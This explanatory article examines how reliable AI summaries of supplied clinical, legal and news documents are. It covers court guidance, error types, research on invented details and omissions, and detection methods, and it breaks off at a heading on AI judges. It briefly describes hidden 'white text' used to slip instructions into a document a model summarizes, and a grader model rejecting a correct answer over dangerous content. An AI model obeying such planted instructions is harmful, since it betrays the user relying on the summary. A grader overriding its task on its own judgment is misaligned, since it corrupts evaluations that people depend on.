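# Is it safe to let AI summarize documents you supply? Errors in clinical, legal and news summaries, and how often people catch them

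## The advice and the reasoning behind it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can condense a long document into a few paragraphs in seconds. When the user supplies the document, the task is called grounded summarization, and the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Doctors use it for consultation notes and hospital records, and lawyers use it for judgments and case files. Many people who would not trust a chatbot to recall a court case or a drug dose will let it summarize a judgment or a patient's record, because the facts are in the text. How far that trust is justified depends on how often the summaries contain errors and how often readers notice them.

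In *Guidance for implementing AI in courts*, the US National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts, advises courts to start with "low-risk tasks such as summarizing documents" or drafting internal messages, and to scale up later. It also tells them that a person must review the output and that they "should assume AI-generated content may contain errors or biases."

Judges in England and Wales have similar advice, but it distinguishes more sharply between tasks. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) lists summarizing large bodies of text first among potentially useful tasks, and includes legal research and legal analysis among tasks it does not recommend. Judges who use a summary must take care that it is accurate, "as with any summary", and "must always read the underlying documents".

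The judiciary objects to using AI for research because it considers AI a poor way to find new information that a judge "cannot verify independently". A judge can check a summary, however, by comparing it with the document. The distinction therefore depends more on what the judge can check than on any finding that models make fewer mistakes when given a document. A judge who follows the instruction to read everything can use the summary as a guide or reminder, but many other users want a summary so that they can skip the reading.

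That guidance still stands. In October 2026 the judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to complement it. According to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report of 13 October 2026, the judiciary began its own AI trials with "lower-risk applications", including summarizing, and also examined how much human checking the output needs. Apparently it does not yet know how much is enough.

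Quebec's courts jointly adopted stricter guidelines for judges in 2026, the Cour d’appel du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. They allow a judge to consider using AI for a "strictly descriptive" summary of a document or of testimony. The summary must contain no appraisal, interpretation, conclusion or "normative selection", and the judge must verify all of it. Every summary leaves things out, and choosing what to omit involves deciding what matters. The ban on normative selection touches on this problem, which the American and English wording does not address.

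Elsewhere in Canada, one court that answered a survey by Canadian Lawyer bars its law clerks from using generative AI to support judicial work, with a few exceptions. Under one exception, clerks may use the AI-generated case summaries on CanLII, a public database of Canadian law, to find their way around a case, but they may not cite the summaries.

### What it means to give a model a document

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks a token, usually one of the likeliest, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that writing well. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the model. Whatever it retains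 about law or medicine is stored in them, but it cannot look up a passage there as it could in a reference book. The English judiciary likewise warns judges that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases.

The context is the text that the model receives for one particular answer: the instructions, the question, any document the user has added, and the words of the answer so far. Putting a document in the context means placing its words in that text. When a model answers from memory, the probability of each new token depends on three things:

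P(next token | question, answer so far; parameters)

When the user supplies a document, it depends on four:

P(next token | document, question, answer so far; parameters)

This is why a supplied text helps. If the document gives a date of 18 March, "18 March" becomes a much more likely continuation where the summary needs a date. But the parameters appear in both expressions, and nothing in the second one limits the answer to what the document contains. The model writes a summary the same way it writes an answer from memory, except that it also has the document to draw on.

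Chatbots that search the web before answering fall between the two cases. The software finds the documents and puts them in the context, and the user may never open them.

Supplying a document also brings risks that asking a question without one does not. The user has to share the text, and the judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. The document may also contain "white text", which is white type on a white background that a person cannot see but a model still receives. The model receives the document and its instructions as one stream of text, so someone can use white text to insert their own instructions.

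### Faithful, factual, and three ways to go wrong

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, the source being the document, transcript or set of documents that the summary is meant to represent. A statement is factual if it is true in the world. The two can come apart, as this invented passage from a housing dispute shows:

> Ms Okafor told the tribunal that she telephoned the landlord's agent about the leak on Monday 4 March 2025. The agent, Mr Hale, thought the call came later that week, but he had kept no note of it. A plumber visited on 18 March and concluded that a cracked pipe had probably caused the damp in the bedroom.

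4 March 2025 was a Tuesday. If telephone records elsewhere in the case confirm a call that day, a summary that has Ms Okafor calling on "Monday 4 March" is faithful but not factual. Silently changing the day to Tuesday makes the summary factual but no longer faithful, since she said Monday. It also removes a small sign that her memory of the date is shaky, in a case where the two sides disagree about the date.

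Researchers who evaluate summaries mostly test for faithfulness. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations in which people looked for "hallucinations", the field's loose word for unfounded output, in machine-written text. Of these, 31 involved summarization. By far the most common test was to compare the output with the input text. Only seven papers checked the output against outside knowledge, and 11 did not make clear what they had compared it with. Some researchers also separate content that contradicts the source from content that the source neither confirms nor rules out. "Tuesday" contradicts the passage above, while a remark that it rained heavily that week would be unverifiable. The English judiciary defines hallucinations as "incorrect or misleading results", which is closer to a test of fact.

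A good summary of the passage might read: "Ms Okafor says she telephoned the agent about the leak on 4 March 2025; Mr Hale thinks the call came later that week but has no note. On 18 March a plumber concluded that a cracked pipe had probably caused the damp in the bedroom." Each version in the table differs from this one in one way.

| Error | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Insertion | Ms Okafor says she telephoned the agent about the leak on 4 March 2025 and confirmed it by email the next day; Mr Hale thinks the call came later that week but has no note. On 18 March a plumber concluded that a cracked pipe had probably caused the damp in the bedroom. |
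| Omission | Ms Okafor says she telephoned the agent about the leak on 4 March 2025. On 18 March a plumber concluded that a cracked pipe had probably caused the damp in the bedroom. |
| Distortion | Ms Okafor says she telephoned the agent about the leak on 4 March 2025; Mr Hale thinks the call came later that week but has no note. On 18 March a plumber concluded that a cracked pipe had caused the damp in the flat. |

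An insertion is a statement that the source does not support. The email is the plainest kind of insertion, a fabrication, which is a specific detail with no basis in the source. The error would matter because a written record would do much to settle the dispute in Ms Okafor's favour.

An omission is something the source establishes and the summary's reader needs, but the summary leaves out. Someone who checked each sentence of the version without Mr Hale against the passage would find every one faithful, but would still think that nobody contests the date.

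A distortion restates something in the source but changes its meaning, certainty, scope, value or speaker. The last version omits "probably" and extends the damp from the bedroom to the whole flat. Both changes involve only a word or two but could affect what the landlord owes.

### The argument in four premises

Court bodies give the advice and the cautions but leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, the case for treating a summary of a supplied document as low risk has four premises:

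1. A supplied text removes the model's need to invent.
2. Invention is the error that matters.
3. Measured error rates for summaries are low.
4. The reader has the source and will catch whatever is still wrong.

How a model uses its context gives some support to the idea that supplying a document removes the need to invent, since the right words become more likely when the document contains them. But they are not guaranteed, and only evidence from actual summaries can show how much models still invent.

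The advice focuses on invention because courts came to know generative AI largely through citations of cases that do not exist. *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that, before Quebec's guidelines came out, the newspaper La Presse found references to non-existent case law in a judge's decision, and that the discovery added urgency to the courts' work on rules. The English guidance similarly gives made-up cases and quotations, wrong statements of the law, and factual errors as its examples of hallucination. A summary that drops one party's evidence fits none of these comfortably, although the guidance warns elsewhere that AI output may be incomplete. The housing example gives a reason to doubt the safety that people with invented citations in mind will naturally feel when the model has a real document to work from, since two of its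 three faulty summaries invent no event, person or document.

Published error rates range from very low to alarming, and much of the variation comes from differences in what counts as an error.

The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts, a joint project of the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, comes closest to officially stating the premise that readers will catch errors. Its *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice* (2025) sorts uses of AI by risk. A use is minimal-risk when little harm could follow and a person can easily verify the output "with general oversight". In moderate-risk uses, errors are "typically discoverable and rectifiable" by a diligent user. Both descriptions concern errors a person could find, but those errors can still do harm if nobody checks. Six months earlier, the consortium's *Principles and Practices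 for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025) had warned of a "natural tendency to place too much trust in AI-generated content", given how polished the output often looks.

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. The error rate would hardly matter, except for the time spent on corrections, if readers caught nearly every error, and careless reading would do little damage if errors were very rare. The argument is weak where summaries contain a fair number of errors of a kind that readers tend to miss.

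### Safer than memory, or safe enough

The advice contains two claims that people easily confuse. The comparative claim is that a model makes fewer or milder errors when it summarizes a supplied document than when it answers from memory. The absolute claim is that the summaries are good enough to rely on after a light check.

Summarizing a supplied text can be safer than answering from memory and still need more than a light check. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 in every 100 answers from memory contain a serious error, compared with 10 in every 100 summaries. Summarizing is then three times safer, but a doctor who reads 20 summaries a day will still see an average of two with serious errors. Evidence that a supplied text substantially reduces errors is enough to show that summarizing is the safer task. Showing that a light check is enough also requires knowing what errors remain,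 how harmful they are, and whether a light check finds them.

Most of the official advice, read with its cautions, makes only the comparative claim that summarizing supplied documents is less risky than some other uses of AI. "Start small" ranks tasks by risk. The English judiciary does not rely on the absolute claim that the risk is low, because it requires judges to read the documents anyway. The difficulty begins when "low risk" is used to decide how much checking is needed, as it is in the consortium's scheme. Minimal-risk uses need only a "human-on-the-loop", who keeps a general eye on the output, while moderate-risk uses need a "human-in-the-loop", who verifies the content before anyone uses it.

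The consortium classifies summaries of meetings as minimal risk and initial summaries of cases as moderate risk. In February 2025 it gave drafting a judicial opinion as an example of moderate risk, but by August it had moved the drafting of substantive opinions to high risk. The consortium recommends testing legal AI tools for hallucination rates, but neither of its papers contains a measured error rate for the summaries it classifies. The amount of checking therefore depends on a judgment about how much harm an error could do and how easily someone would spot it.

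The absolute claim matters more as official encouragement to use AI grows. When the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, first issued AI guidelines in 2024, it aimed to raise awareness of the risks and invited judges to explore safe uses. The stated objective of the second edition is to encourage judges to use AI in ways consistent with judicial principles, the journalist Jessica Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. A court that follows this encouragement has to decide how closely its staff will read each kind of summary. Under the consortium's scheme, staff would give a meeting summary that attributes a decision to the wrong person a general look, but would check a case summary with the same mistake against the source.

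## Why a model adds things the document does not say

The first premise is that a model doesn't have to make things up when it is given a text. Whether that is true depends on how the model picks each word.

Suppose a model is summarizing the housing passage and has written "On 18 March a plumber". The passage makes "concluded" a likely next word, but the training text contains many sentences that continue "a plumber from" or "a plumber sent by", so these also have some probability. If the model picks "from", the next words have to refer to a firm, and the passage doesn't name one. "From an unnamed firm" would still be faithful, but people rarely write that, so a typical company name may well be more likely. Once the model has written a name, the words that follow will tend to fit it, because the name is now part of the text the model is continuing.

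Telling a model to use only the document can make an invented name less likely but cannot rule it out, because nothing in the procedure checks each word against the document. Removing chance from the choice of words doesn't rule it out either. Most models have a temperature setting, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token, which may be the invented name. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 openly available models on questions about supplied documents and found that most invented answers less often at higher temperatures.

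### Inside the network

A model computes its probabilities in a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention heads bring forward information from earlier tokens, including those of the document, to the point where the next token is due. The feed-forward networks then work on whatever has arrived there, and they seem to hold much of what the model learned in training. Every part adds its result to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Leaving out some technical steps:

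score of a token = sum from the attention heads + sum from the feed-forward networks + starting value of the latest token

The model scores each possible name by adding the contributions of its attention heads and feed-forward networks. The increase in score comes mostly from the attention heads for a name that appears in the document, and mostly from the feed-forward networks for a name that is merely typical of plumbing firms.

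*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) measured the two influences in a small version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. The study used AI-written answers and news summaries in which human reviewers had marked statements that the supplied text contradicted or did not support. The researchers calculated how closely each new token matched the parts of the document that each attention head weighted most, and how far each feed-forward network shifted the predicted words. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher on the accurate texts than on the faulty ones. The feed-forward networks in the later layers shifted the predictions more on the faulty texts.

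To test whether these differences cause errors, the researchers interfered with the model while it processed accurate texts. Disrupting the attention heads that copy from the document, or amplifying the later feed-forward networks, made the accurate wording less likely than the same interference did elsewhere in the network. Sometimes the copying heads had missed the relevant passage. More often, the model had retrieved the right information but lost it before generating the text.

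A detector based on the two measurements gave a faulty text a higher score than an accurate one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The measurements therefore capture only part of what goes wrong, and they come from models much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots. But they show that the stored patterns remain active while the model has the right text to work from.

### How models learned to add

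Models learned some of their tendency to add facts from the examples developers once used to teach summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied models trained on about 200,000 BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary. That summary was the journalist's introduction, which the compilers of the dataset had removed from the article. Journalists may state a fact, such as the year, only in the introduction, so a summary could contain facts that were missing from the text the model was given.

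Three annotators compared each of 500 such introductions with its article. In 76.9% of the introductions, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. Models that learned from such pairs were, in effect, trained to include details the source lacks. Between 73.1% and 79.3% of their summaries contained unsupported words, about the same share as the journalists' introductions.

The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the models' were false. One article in the study was about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative who was standing for mayor of London, and did not mention the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added 2016, but the same sentence called him Zac Goldwin and described him as seeking to become Labour's candidate.

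These rates do not apply to current chatbots, which are trained on far more varied text and trained to follow instructions, so a user can at least tell them to keep to the document. The change in training data has not eliminated the problem, however. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes models of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation as fluent summarizers that still produce unsupported phrases, and proposes training them further on examples with the faulty phrases marked.

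### When the document is silent

A format can create gaps for a model to fill, just as a single word did with the missing name of the plumber's firm. A clinical note normally has a heading for the physical examination, and AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, have sometimes listed examinations there that nobody performed.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) gave five models sets of news articles or conversations, asked for a summary of the material on a particular topic, and told the models to reply "No insights found" if there was none. In 250 cases, the documents did not cover the topic, though it was related to them. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote a summary anyway 44% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 79% of the time. Llama 3.1 did best, declining to write a summary in about 71% of the news cases.

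Roig set a similar trap by including questions about people, things or details that the documents did not contain. Software generated the documents from a database, so every question had a known answer. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, roughly a short book, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the questions about absent facts, and other leading models in the test did so for between 5% and 7%. A model could be good at finding facts and still invent them. Qwen3 235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had an overall accuracy of about 89% but made up answers to more than 20% of the questions about absent facts.

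An ordinary request for a summary is less likely than these tests to lead a model to invent details, because the model can leave out whatever the document lacks. The risk rises again when the user asks for particular headings, or for "the tenant's medical evidence" in a file that has none. Allowing the model to answer "not stated" helps, but the models that Belem and colleagues tested had that option and often didn't use it.

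### When the document contradicts the training

A document may conflict with what the model learned in training because it reports later events, contains a mistake, or describes an unusual case. If the model follows its training instead of the document, it may correct or soften something in the source, or add a detail that fits what it learned.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested six models on questions that each model answered consistently from memory. They supplied passages that agreed with the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage said that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Contradictions made little difference when a model only had to copy out the sentence containing the answer. But when the models had to work out the answer from the passage, they all did worse on contradictory passages,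 even though they were told to ignore their own beliefs. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which scored about 31 points lower on absurd passages than on passages that agreed with its training.

Summarizing falls between copying and working things out, and the risk of error grows as the model rewords more. *FEQA* (2020) found the same pattern in an earlier generation of systems. Summaries made of copied sentences were largely faithful, and factual errors became more frequent as the systems reworded more.

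Other experiments are more reassuring. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four out of five models followed a single supplied passage about 94% to 100% of the time when nothing else in the prompt suggested the competing answer. The tests in *Task Matters* were multiple-choice, and a list of options can itself suggest the answer a model learned in training, but a request to summarize one document contains no such list.

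*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) shows that such details of presentation can strongly affect whether a model answers from the context or from memory. The researchers gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. But when the researchers replaced the usual question with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the share of remembered answers in one model changed by 95 percentage points. When they replaced the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, all 31 models followed the context more often. Documents that people want summarized are mostly coherent passages, so this result gives the premise some support.

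Clinical and legal documents also contain many hedged statements, such as what a patient reports or a tenant alleges. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told small open models either that the grass is "definitely" purple or that an "unverified rumor" says it is. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, then completed "The grass is" with "purple" about 90% of the time after the confident version and 14% after the rumour.

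The researchers also found part of the cause, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks how authoritative a claim sounds. Swapping only this pattern's values between the confident and hedged prompts reproduced 30% to 68% of the difference in answers, depending on the model, while swapping values along random patterns did almost nothing. A pattern derived from questions about colours had little effect on questions about materials, so it does not control in general whether a model relies on the document or its memory. The effect also may not extend far beyond such short prompts, since *Three Regimes* cites earlier work that found almost no relation between assertive wording and a model's use of real documents.

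In summaries of a single coherent document, missing information seems to be a more serious cause of additions than models overriding what the document says. Models usually follow the document when it contains an answer, but any detail it leaves out can only come from patterns they learned in training.

### Long inputs, many documents and extra reasoning

A longer document gives the model more text to search and keep track of. In Roig's tests, the best model's rate of invented answers nearly tripled when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10%. That last figure probably overstates the effect of length alone, because only 11 of the 35 models could accept that much text. GLM 4.5, which invented answers less than 2% of the time at the shortest length, was not among them. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and tested no closed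 models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Studies of actual summaries also suggest that models are less faithful to longer documents. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human and AI summaries of scientific papers and found that humans' lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers to 0.57 for the longest. For whole books, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the usual scores for short texts. Summary sentences unrelated to any key fact of the book tended to score lowest. That test used older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may handle long texts better.

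The number of documents seems to matter less. When Belem and colleagues increased the set from two documents to ten, the share of summary points counted as hallucinated changed by no more than five percentage points for most models. That share was high throughout, reaching 75% for conversations, but it included every point that failed to match a prepared list of relevant facts, whether or not the model had invented it. When the researchers examined more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general. However, adding documents made the models more likely to write about topics the documents did not cover.

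When a model merges documents, it can report agreement that does not exist. Suppose the housing file also contains a surveyor's report that blames the damp on poor ventilation. A summary that begins "Both experts blamed the pipe" would attribute one expert's finding to both. Belem and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models for only the points that two or more documents shared. The summaries became shorter, but the error rate rose by about ten percentage points for news and four for conversations. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble telling which points the documents had in common.

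Many recent models reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to reconsider a draft. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested GPT-4.1 with eight sets of reasoning instructions, such as to criticize and revise its own draft, along with three models that have built-in reasoning (o1, o3 and GPT-5). Instructions to reason often brought the summary closer to one a person had written but could make it less faithful to the source. GPT-5 had the best faithfulness scores, but a larger allowance for a model's built-in reasoning could lower factual consistency.

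Part of this trade-off may come from how the summaries are measured. If human reference summaries contain outside details, as the BBC introductions did, a summary can resemble them more closely by adding details too. GPT-5 also differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides its reasoning, so the comparison cannot show that reasoning made it more faithful.

### Additions in summaries of clinical trials

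Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested the premise under conditions that should have favoured it. The sources were short, structured records of 200 completed trials. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every record in 150 to 200 words, once for healthcare providers, once for patients and once for insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment. The prompts prohibited information from outside the record and told the models to acknowledge missing data, and the temperature was set to zero.

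An annotator scored 51 of the 1,800 summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, and the next lowest was 2.29, for the accuracy of numbers and other facts. With scores of 1, 2 or 3, an average of 1.55 is possible only if between 23 and 37 of the 51 summaries received a 1. The annotator therefore found a clear violation in at least 45% of the sample, despite the explicit prohibition on unsupported claims.

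These figures are tentative because the sample is small and only one person annotated it, so we can't tell whether a second annotator would have agreed. The scale also doesn't weigh harm separately. An unsupported claim counts as a clear violation whether it exaggerates a benefit or only explains how a type of drug works.

The records may have made additions more likely. Each had seven fields, including the trial's title, treatments and results, but none specifically for side effects or dosing, which a doctor expects in a summary. The missing fields leave the same kind of gap as an empty heading in a clinical note.

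Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small language model that estimates whether a text supports a sentence. Its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's on unsupported claims (−0.058, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A sentence about how a drug works can sound compatible with the record and score well, even if the record contains nothing about how the drug works. Giving the summarizing models ten related research abstracts per trial raised the automatic scores by only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because those scores don't reflect unsupported claims, the gain does not show that extra text reduces them.

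### Additions that are true, likely or helpful

An addition is not always a mistake. Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may draw on outside knowledge if this improves it and the result is factual. A sports report, for example, benefits from a writer who understands the game. They also noted that researchers had not agreed on this. The housing passage shows why a general rule is difficult.

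A true fact that the source lacks may be harmless or may affect the outcome. Telling readers of a news summary that Belfast is in the United Kingdom changes nothing important. But pointing out that the date Ms Okafor gave as a Monday was a Tuesday introduces a doubt that neither side had raised, so the reader needs to know that the summarizer added it.

An inference is faithful if it must be true whenever the source is true. On Ms Okafor's account, the plumber came 14 days after the call, and a summary can faithfully include that calculation if it attributes it to her. "The landlord sent a plumber two weeks after she complained" is a reasonable guess, but it adds who sent the plumber, which isn't in the passage. It also states the disputed two-week gap as fact, though the gap was shorter if Mr Hale is right about the call.

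Background explanations are often what a lay reader needs most. Defining a technical term seldom causes trouble, but adding "Landlords are usually responsible for repairing pipes" is riskier, because the rule depends on the place and the lease, and a tenant could easily mistake it for one of the tribunal's findings. In Williams's sample, the summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims than the others, which Williams links to the extra rewording and inference that plain language requires. Putting background in a separate note headed "Background, not from the document" would prevent readers from mistaking it for the document's content.

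People who check summaries for a study have to decide such cases, usually with little guidance. Only six of the 64 human evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed gave the reviewers examples.

AI judges, the models that researchers use to compare summaries with their sources, have particular trouble recognizing additions that are true. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and inserted a true or false description of a person or place. The judges had to sort 1,336 summaries by whether they contained a true addition, a false one or none. GPT-4o scored 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing, and looking up evidence raised its score only to 0.50. The true additions caused most of the difficulty. The researchers attribute this to what the judge learned in training,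 which leads it to accept "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" even though the article never says so.

The same bias can also make a model that grades answers reject a faithful one. Sun, Bai and Dredze describe a case in which GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer about toothache matched the correct answer, that home treatment is possible. It did match, but it also repeated the supplied text's advice to put motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because that advice was dangerous.

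## What summaries leave out

Omissions also matter, so the second premise, that invented facts are the errors that matter, is incomplete. Every summary leaves out most of its source, so a missing fact counts as an omission only if the reader needs it.

The same summary can therefore be complete for one reader and not for another. A contractor repairing Ms Okafor's flat needs to know about the cracked pipe and the damp bedroom. The contractor doesn't need to know about Mr Hale's doubts over the date of the phone call, but the tribunal deciding the dispute does.

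Checking a summary for omissions takes more work than checking it for insertions. A checker can find insertions by looking in the source for support for each statement in the summary. To find omissions, the checker has to read the whole source, judge which facts the reader needs, and look for each of them in the summary. The work grows with the length of the source.

### Deciding what the reader needs

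One approach is to grade each missing fact by its effect on a later decision. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) did this in *MED-OMIT* for summaries of what patients tell their doctors. They had GPT-4 break each conversation into separate facts and mark which ones the summary lacked. GPT-4 also listed possible diagnoses and graded each fact as critical, important or other. A summary loses 1 point for each missing critical fact, 0.5 for each important one and 0.1 for any other.

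In one example, a patient called Stephanie complained of tiredness and dizziness, and the summary lost 1.8 points for leaving out five facts. It lost 1 point for her low haemoglobin, which could explain the tiredness, and 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function. It lost 0.1 each for a trip to the mountains of Vermont, the two cheeseburgers she ate while travelling, and the absence of breathlessness. But Schumacher and colleagues point out that the Vermont trip could be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

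To catch facts that matter only for an unlikely diagnosis, the method also considers whether other facts point the same way. If n facts support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason, leaving out any one of them costs at least 1/n:

penalty = sum over the missing facts of the larger of (grade, 1/n)

Fever, headache and chills can all be signs of inflammation, so a doctor could still recognize the inflammation from a summary that left out the fever, and the minimum penalty for that omission is a third of a point. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to a *Listeria* infection, the penalty for leaving it out is a full point.

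Three doctors checked 330 of GPT-4's judgments. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade before they gave their own.

Doctors' past choices can also show what belongs in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would cover when summarizing the stay. Their program takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences and reports any that an AI-written summary does not cover. Two doctors reviewed the top ten reports for each of 25 summaries. On average, 5.6 of the ten were clinically meaningful omissions according to at least one doctor. This method can miss important facts that doctors routinely forgot to include, because the model would give those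 facts low scores.

Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians marked 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The difference was smaller in another evaluation they cite, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

Another kind of test measures whether a summary still supports the right decision, without using a list of facts. In *DistillNote*, Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to predict heart failure from hospital admission notes or from AI-written summaries of them. They measured how often a model gave a patient with heart failure a higher predicted risk than a patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect record would score 1. The average score was 0.939 with the full notes, which averaged 412 words, and 0.900 with the shortest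 summaries, which averaged 87.

Cutting almost four fifths of the text therefore did little harm to performance on this task. But many parts of a note can point to heart failure, so the prediction can still be right when any one of them is missing. The test also cannot detect the loss of a fact unrelated to heart failure, such as a penicillin allergy.

An AI judge gave the shortest summaries the best marks for factual accuracy, although they were the worst for predicting heart failure. A shorter summary makes fewer statements that could be wrong, so a check that looks only for invented details can give a summary a better score for leaving things out. Two clinicians preferred the longest version to the shortest in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions.

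### Correct answers with gaps

Newer models can omit a lot even when they invent nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models and three experts answered the same questions about 24 papers bearing on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice causes breast cancer in people. The researchers merged the experts' answers into reference answers, then compared 75 of each model's long answers with them by hand. GPT-5 made 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68, but neither model's answers contained any fabrications or distortions.

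The omission counts make the models look worse than they were. The reference combined three people's answers, so each expert would also have fallen short of it. Most of the omissions were minor, and some of the experts' points were irrelevant to the question. GPT-5 also made 62 points that the paper supported and no expert had mentioned, and Gemini made 51.

The more serious gaps concerned the quality of the research. The models often didn't comment on a study's sample size, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. Someone relying on their answers would have read accurate statements about a study but too little warning of its weaknesses.

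The models did make errors of invention elsewhere in the study. When the researchers asked for contradictions within each paper, GPT-5 fabricated or misread two and Gemini 2.5 Pro one. GPT-5 also found only one of the 13 contradictions that a human reader had identified in the full papers, but it found 12 when given just the relevant passages.

### Why a missing fact is hard to detect

An omission is harder still to find, because there is no passage in the summary to check. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on a very simple version of the problem. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

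A short conventional program could identify the missing items perfectly. The models' scores combined the share of missing items they found with the share of their answers that were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2%, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%.

The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find lines added to the poems and code. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. But the added lines came from Harry Potter and stood out far more than a missing line of verse, which may explain some of the difference between the two tests.

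Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is that a missing line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens for the model's attention heads to pick out. When they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and two weaker models improved proportionally more. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the marker also shows where to look. The models date from early 2025, so current ones may do better.

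Models have similar trouble when there is no original to compare with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word. When two items were missing, the models recovered them only 10% to 15% of the time, although they added about one item on average to lists that were complete. More capable models added items more readily but were no better at finding the missing ones.

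A real summary is harder to check than the edited copies in *AbsenceBench*, because it rewords the source and should leave most of it out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, therefore look for the effect of a fact instead of searching the summary for it. They change the fact in the source and measure how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary:

dependence on the fact = log P(summary | source) − log P(summary | source with the fact changed)

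Changing the date of the plumber's visit in the housing passage from 18 March to 25 March would make a summary with the date 18 March much less likely, but would barely change the likelihood of one that omits the date.

The researchers tested this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where only one summary in each pair contained a particular fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities. The best existing method they tried scored 0.640. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a low-cost detector for French medical texts and described its results as satisfactory. The researchers adapted that detector to English, and it scored 0.501 on the meeting summaries.

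The new method lost much of its advantage when Karkehabadi and colleagues accounted for the effect of rewording the source, with scores falling to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also needs someone to name the fact to test, so it cannot find omissions that nobody has thought of.

### AI judges on clinical notes

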